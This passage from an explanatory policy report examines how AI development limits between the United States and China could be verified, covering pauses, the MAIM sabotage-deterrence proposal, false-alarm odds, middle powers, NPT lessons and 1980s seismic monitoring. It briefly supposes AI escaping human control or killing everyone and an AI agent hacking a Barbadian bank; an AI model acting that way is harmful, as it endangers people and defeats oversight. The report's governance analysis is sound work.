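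This condition matters because a leader that thinks it is 12 months ahead but is really only six months ahead would use up its entire lead in a six-month pause. Public releases would not be enough to establish the size of the lead, so the leader would have to review other evidence often and be able to end the pause at short notice. Chips that accumulated during the pause could also make a resumed race faster than the original one.

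The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that researchers mainly need more time to develop methods for controlling AI, and that the United States and China could jointly create some of that time. On this view, a short pause is useful if researchers have work ready for it, such as testing a new monitoring system. An end date also makes a pause easier to accept for a side that fears falling behind permanently. If each side promises to stop only after the other does, neither may ever stop. They can avoid that deadlock by stopping on the same day for a fixed number of weeks. The risk is small because a side that cheats undetected gains only a few weeks.

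### Going ahead without the holdout

The leading companies could also start with domestic limits. American developers are ahead, so rules for them alone would cover many of the models most likely to become dangerous first. Inspectors would gain experience, and their methods could later be used to verify an agreement with China. The United States could adopt outside testing, incident reports and better security without giving up any of its lead, since none of these requires slower development.

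A deeper cut is harder to justify making alone. If the holdout keeps its pace, the leader delays stronger AI only by the length of its lead, then faces a rival that has stronger AI and no agreement to limit it. The leader also gives up a concession it might have traded. But a country that refuses every limit on itself can hardly persuade others that it would keep a joint one. The most sensible first steps are probably those that give up little of the lead and produce something a rival can check, such as an audited figure for how much compute each company uses to develop stronger models.

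### Threats to disable data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that great powers can restrain each other without an agreement. If one state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, they reason, its rivals are harmed whether it succeeds or loses control of what it has built. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, for example by secretly degrading its training runs or bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage may deter a state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe that it already exists.

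The proposal addresses the holdout problem because a threat doesn't require the agreement of the state it is meant to restrain. Large data centres are also visible and easy to damage. To keep the threats from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow outsiders some view into them.

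The coalition in MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would also use force, but only after other measures had failed. A member of the team imagines the coalition telling a holdout to accept monitoring or face almost any action needed to stop it, including the destruction of its AI infrastructure, even if the holdout regarded that as grounds for war. The researcher argues that leaders would make this threat if they believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but acknowledges that leaders do not believe this today. MIRI's coalition would publish a limit and inspect compliance, so a state could stay safe by complying, while under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

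That lack of a clear line is a serious weakness of MAIM. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but a "destabilising" AI project looks much like an ordinary one, and much of the difference is in software. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining the thresholds and watching rival projects are among the hard problems that technology alone will not solve.

Timing makes it worse, because a finished model can fit on a few portable drives, so destroying a data centre after training may leave copies elsewhere. An attacker has to act earlier, when it knows least about what the project will produce, and it has to know where the project is. Threatening known sites gives a government reason to scatter its chips, bury them or keep them secret, which works against the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues want. An attack could also end inspections, as the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants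 ended the regular checks on its uranium.

Each country would threaten the other. The United States is ahead now, so under MAIM China has the stronger reason to attack. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* warns that as a race nears its end, the country in second place has a strong incentive to cripple the other's AI by any means necessary, which could start a war. Both countries have nuclear weapons. An attack on a commercial data centre might also disable hospitals or military systems that use it, and the victim could not be sure that the attacker meant to stop there.

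### Acting on a false alarm

In the earlier example of a fairly good check, an alarm meant only a 49% chance of cheating, so a government that attacked on that alarm would hit an innocent country slightly more often than a guilty one. If the check wrongly flags 5% of compliant parties and inspectors use it on ten of them every year, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

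If a second, independent check of the same quality also raised an alarm, the probability that cheating had occurred would rise from 49% to about 94%. This is a strong reason to confirm an alarm before acting on it, but a short breakout may not leave time to do so. Two agencies that rely on the same informant also count as only one check.

Fear of AI lowers the standard of proof for an attack. Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping a real project. If a leader is 49% confident that the project is real, the attack has about a one in four chance of preventing a disaster, so it appears worthwhile if the disaster would be more than about four times as bad as the attack. A leader who thinks the disaster is human extinction will consider almost any alarm sufficient, including many false ones. That belief makes MIRI's threat credible, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely unless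 the rules require confirmation and begin with reversible steps, such as an urgent inspection or a demand to switch chips off.

Secret sabotage creates a second kind of false alarm, in which a country mistakes ordinary failures for an attack. Meta's Llama 3 training run had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day from ordinary causes. An engineer who knew that a rival was trying to degrade training runs might take a cluster of such failures for sabotage, and the government might retaliate for a failure caused by a faulty cable. An attacker could also use this uncertainty to avoid being identified, which would weaken deterrence because a threat works best when the target knows who carried it out. The new US-China channel would be the obvious place to ask about a suspicious failure, but the two governments have not said publicly who would answer or how quickly.

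## What say do people outside the leading companies and countries have?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would also affect people in other countries. It would help determine which AI models a Kenyan bank can buy and whether a German company may train competing ones. Neither Kenya nor Germany takes part in talks between the two countries.

The people who write the limits also gain from them, sometimes unintentionally. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models but forbid new training runs as large as GPT-4's. A country without a model trained at that scale when the treaty took effect could not legally train one. It would have to rent access from companies that already had one, most of them American or Chinese. The draft's restrictions on research would also make it hard for the country to match those models with less compute.

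In September Amodei asked Washington to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, called this a red flag and said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the Canadian government has since announced that it will invest $1.6 billion in Cohere. When every company has something to gain, it makes sense to give people outside the industry a say in the terms.

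Other countries have already seen how little say they have. SecurityWeek reported that the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that the administration did not seriously consider the effects on allies. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

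### Two parties or two hundred?

One argument for a small club is that few countries matter technically. *Capability club*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, reports that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that verification based on compute therefore needs fewer players to agree. A small club also means that fewer people see the secrets that inspections expose.

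Small groups of governments also reach agreement faster. Suppose each government has an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, and all must accept it. The text would pass 90% of the time with two governments and 36% of the time with twenty, but only about once in 17,000 attempts with 190. Real governments influence one another, so the actual odds are better, but negotiators often win wide support by asking governments for less.

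The AI summits seem to fit this pattern. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 29 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on the risks of frontier models. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement partly because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance", as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes. In Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration based on voluntary guidance and shared resources, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

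The case for wider participation is both moral and practical. People have a claim to be heard on rules that may decide their safety and income. And if American inspectors announced that China had cheated, other governments would have to decide whether to join sanctions on the word of an interested party. Many would remember the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. The question was not about inspections, but the answers suggest that a purely US-Chinese inspectorate would initially have little credibility in other countries.

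Countries that host AI chips also have to cooperate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can avoid location-based checks by renting data centres in another jurisdiction. Chinese companies already rent much of their compute abroad, so if a pact bound only the two powers, inspectors would have to ask other governments for access.

These arguments apply to different stages, because a few governments can draft an agreement quickly but many have to carry it out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967, and other states won changes before it opened for signature in July 1968.

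### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections.

In return, Article IV promises these members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The non-nuclear states also declined to make the treaty permanent at the start, so the members would decide after 25 years whether to extend it.

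West Germany, Japan and other industrial states also complained that inspectors might learn their trade secrets while American competitors escaped inspection, a concern AI companies would recognise. To share the burden, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Inspecting those plants could not show that either country was free of nuclear weapons, since the treaty lets both have them.

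The non-nuclear members received much of the technology. The IAEA helps about 150 countries with nuclear power, radiotherapy, farming and other uses, although exporting states tightly restrict enrichment equipment. But in 2008 those exporters exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and is not a member, from their usual conditions. The exemption gave India access to trade that the non-nuclear members had obtained by giving up the right to nuclear weapons.

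Disarmament came late and remains incomplete. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 38,000 in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026.

Most non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have still kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty helped keep the number low, as did alliances and the cost of a bomb. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated, but a fairer treaty would probably not have stopped them, because they wanted weapons for their own security or ambitions.

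Resentment did more damage to inspections. Brazil has refused to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look harder for undeclared work, until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Egypt refuses while Israel stays outside the treaty. Both governments may have other reasons, but the broken promise gives them one they can defend publicly. An AI agreement would be more exposed to this problem because its members would have to accept tougher checks every few years as compute requirements fell.

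The non-nuclear states had the most leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers supported a complete test ban by 1996 and a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States signed the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the zone does not exist. The non-nuclear states no longer have a renewal vote to withhold. Outsiders to an AI pact would do better with a limit that needs regular renewal, although each renewal would also give a reluctant great power a chance to leave.

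### What Plan A offers everyone else

The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. In Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China bring in other countries "at some point", as observers with almost no real vote. These countries follow the rules and confine AI-driven economic growth to closely monitored zones. In exchange, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of future wealth. Alexander considers including them a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. This is his own view, not the project's official position.

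This is close to the nuclear bargain, in which most members comply in exchange for technology and a few make the decisions. It is better in some respects, because the two leaders would limit themselves from the start and published research would let outsiders judge the risks. But the observers could not block a decision to raise the capability ceiling, even though a higher ceiling would endanger them as much as anyone if the forecasters are right.

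The order of payment also matters, because observers could do little to enforce either a promise to share future wealth or a promise to disarm. Data centres in the observers' own countries are a stronger guarantee, because a host government could take control of the chips if the two powers broke their word. That possibility might make the two powers reluctant to build them there.

### What can outsiders withhold?

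According to Astral Codex Ten, all the companies and factories that matter for advanced chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The plan still depends on the cooperation of those client states, which include the Netherlands (home of ASML), Taiwan (TSMC) and South Korea (Samsung and SK Hynix). Their governments could refuse to export anything not recorded in a shared registry and share the registry with inspectors from other countries.

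Whether they could defy Washington is much less certain. Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, largely because of American pressure, and Washington has legal power over the machines' export because they contain American parts. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. These states could probably insist on taking part and on seeing the data, but not on terms that the United States firmly opposed.

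Taiwan would also pose a diplomatic problem, since China claims it and it is not a member of the UN. One precedent is the IAEA's inspection of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which has continued for decades under an arrangement involving the United States, even though Taiwan is not an IAEA member.

Large markets give countries a different kind of leverage. Suppose accepting outside tests would cost a company 5% of its revenue, and each of four countries provides 4%. The company would lose less by leaving any one of them than by complying. If all four set the same condition, refusing would cost it 16%, so it would comply. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members form such a coalition and require testing before release and independent audits for access to their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*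 (2026).

Governments could cover internal models too by barring a company from selling anything until it lets evaluators examine all its models. But carrying out this threat would hurt the country that made it, because its own banks and hospitals would lose the software. The US government can also cut off access first, as the June order showed.

International bodies could supply people and places that neither rival controls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips would check the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. An international office could start with a small staff because only the largest training runs would be covered.

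However, staff whom every party accepts as neutral are hard to find, as Iran's distrust of the IAEA shows. Many governments also lack the necessary experts. The UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Unless governments without experts get training and money, most inspectors would come from the same few countries as the leading companies.

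### Calls from New York, Paris and Bridgetown

In the autumn of 2026, governments outside the two leading powers made three joint appeals.

| | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| First backers | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups | The UN secretary-general and the prime minister of Barbados |
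| Main request | Explore an international institution that can enable verification | Common evaluation, incident alerts and clear responsibilities | A global framework for managing AI risks |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

The Norwegian-Finnish text comes closest to calling for verification. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. It also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, the concern behind Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

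Its first signers included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan as well as European states. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the text left the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By late November the number of signatory states had risen to 32.

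Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes.

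ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the terms in most detail. Developers promise to disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut models down. Non-sensitive test results will go into a public repository in a standard format. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

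None of these terms limits how fast or how far a company may develop AI, but a shared format for test results and regular access for evaluators would be useful to a later agreement that did. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

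In Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a global framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The formal call issued there asked states only to begin discussions. Guterres wants compatible national systems, independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A proposed fund to help countries build AI expertise aims for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration named no donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to push for the deadline.

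Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an AI company to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and she wants a buyer to be able to switch off what it has bought. A small state could write both demands into its own contracts. They would give it some control over the AI it uses, though they would not slow development.

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from around the world. An advisory body recommended such a panel in 2024, along with a regular global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*. The panel assesses evidence and cannot inspect anyone, but it can change what inspectors look for. One of its papers stresses testing models in local languages, and panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English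 alone might miss failures that matter to speakers of those languages. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first dialogue, in July, had never taken part in a debate on AI before.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach of seeking a global agreement. Spielkamp argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that such an agreement takes years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws on AI, hacking and liability now, with prison terms or fines in the billions. This would probably work faster against reckless companies, but it would do little about a state that wanted to race ahead on AI, and it would again leave enforcement to the governments of the largest markets.

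### Should middle powers build their own?

"Middle powers" is a loose name for countries such as Canada, Japan, India and the larger EU members, which have some influence in AI but cannot match the leaders alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the Norwegian-Finnish call, which Britain did not sign at first, as a promising sign of such coordination and argues that Britain should help lead it. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

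Several proposals go beyond coordination. In November 2025, a group that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called on mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, warning of a choice between dependence and weakness, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus, which European countries created by combining their efforts to compete with American aircraft makers. The article argues that a bloc with its own AI could get better terms from both powers by credibly threatening to switch suppliers.

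Leicht argues that if frontier AI is as decisive and the United States as unreliable as they seem, a country needs its own frontier system, whatever the cost, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". But Leicht notes that middle powers have failed for years to get near the frontier, and still sees secure access deals and mutual dependence as the best route to the best outcome.

A third group with frontier models would have a stronger claim to a vote, but it would also complicate restraint, because it would be another party to inspect and another possible holdout. If it caught up during a pause, the leaders would have less reason to keep pausing. Middle powers that mainly want a limit would do better to spend their money on evaluators, neutral data centres and chip tracking, which would make them useful to an agreement without adding to the race.

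### Researchers, journalists and the public

Some of the best public evidence on AI hardware comes from people without government backing. Epoch AI has estimated who owns most of the world's frontier chips, and reporters have found people selling smuggled chips. Such work lets a third government compare two rival countries' claims with evidence that neither rival supplied.

Independent monitoring has limits. It reveals more about the more open country, because researchers can read American building permits and company filings much more easily than Chinese ones. Researchers also depend on commercial satellites, and governments can restrict access to the images. In October 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to images of the area from the most detailed commercial satellite then in orbit. A state that disliked independent monitoring of data centres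 could try something similar.

Campaigners can put limits on the agenda but cannot check compliance. In 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN, asking governments to agree on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

Polls give campaigners a strong argument, at least in the United States. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI, either ever or until someone had shown it to be safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development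 without regulation.

These surveys covered goals but not the burdens of verification. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Public opinion could make it easier for a leader to sign a limit, but the surveys provide little evidence about which checks voters would accept.

### A test ban that outsiders offered to check

In the 1980s, private scientists and six governments outside the arms race tried to settle a dispute over verification themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, arguing among other things that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban.

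The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, known as the Six-Nation Initiative, first appealed for a halt to the arms race in 1984. In Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, the group offered to send its own experts to monitor the American and Soviet test sites, and to place observers at seismic stations elsewhere in both countries. Gorbachev welcomed the offer, but Ronald Reagan turned it down, so the group never could test whether neutral monitoring worked.

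The scientists got further because they needed only one government's permission to begin. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had no official role in arms control. Its physicist Thomas Cochran worked with Yevgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Academy agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. Scientists from both countries would run them, and private donors paid the American side's costs.

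American seismologists had the first station recording in early July, at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the test site. Two more followed at Bayanaul and Karasu. The Soviet Union was not testing, so the team measured background noise and how well the rock carried vibrations. In September 1987 Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes as a trial. Background noise at the stations was low, and the hard rock carried high-frequency waves unusually well, so even small explosions would stand out.

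This evidence bore directly on an American accusation that the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of each explosion from its seismic magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. Explosions in Kazakhstan's hard rock register higher magnitudes at distant stations than equal explosions in Nevada. An analyst who ignored a difference of 0.35 would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would appear to be 290. Measurements inside the Soviet Union helped seismologists estimate the correction and so distinguish violations from legal tests.

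Both governments limited the project. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet military had the American stations switched off during tests, so the stations never recorded the events that would most need checking under a treaty. In late 1986, the American government would let Soviet scientists visit the planned Nevada sites only if they also attended a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring explosions, and they declined.

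The stations changed the debate in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union accepted monitoring on its territory. Congress dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and a 1990 protocol to the 1974 treaty provided for seismic monitoring inside both countries. Gorbachev's wider opening to the West was probably the main cause of these steps, but the scientists had shown that foreign instruments could operate near a secret site.

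They did not bring about a test ban. The Reagan administration also wanted to keep testing for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons, and seismic monitoring could not remove that objection. Trump's wish to protect the American lead in AI is likewise an objection that better verification would not remove.

Scientists could still run a similar trial for AI. American and Chinese researchers could monitor one university cluster in each country with a network tap and random re-runs, and publish the false alarms along with the successes. Both governments would have to allow the trial, but they wouldn't have to open their most advanced laboratories. The host should not be allowed to switch the equipment off when the work becomes sensitive.
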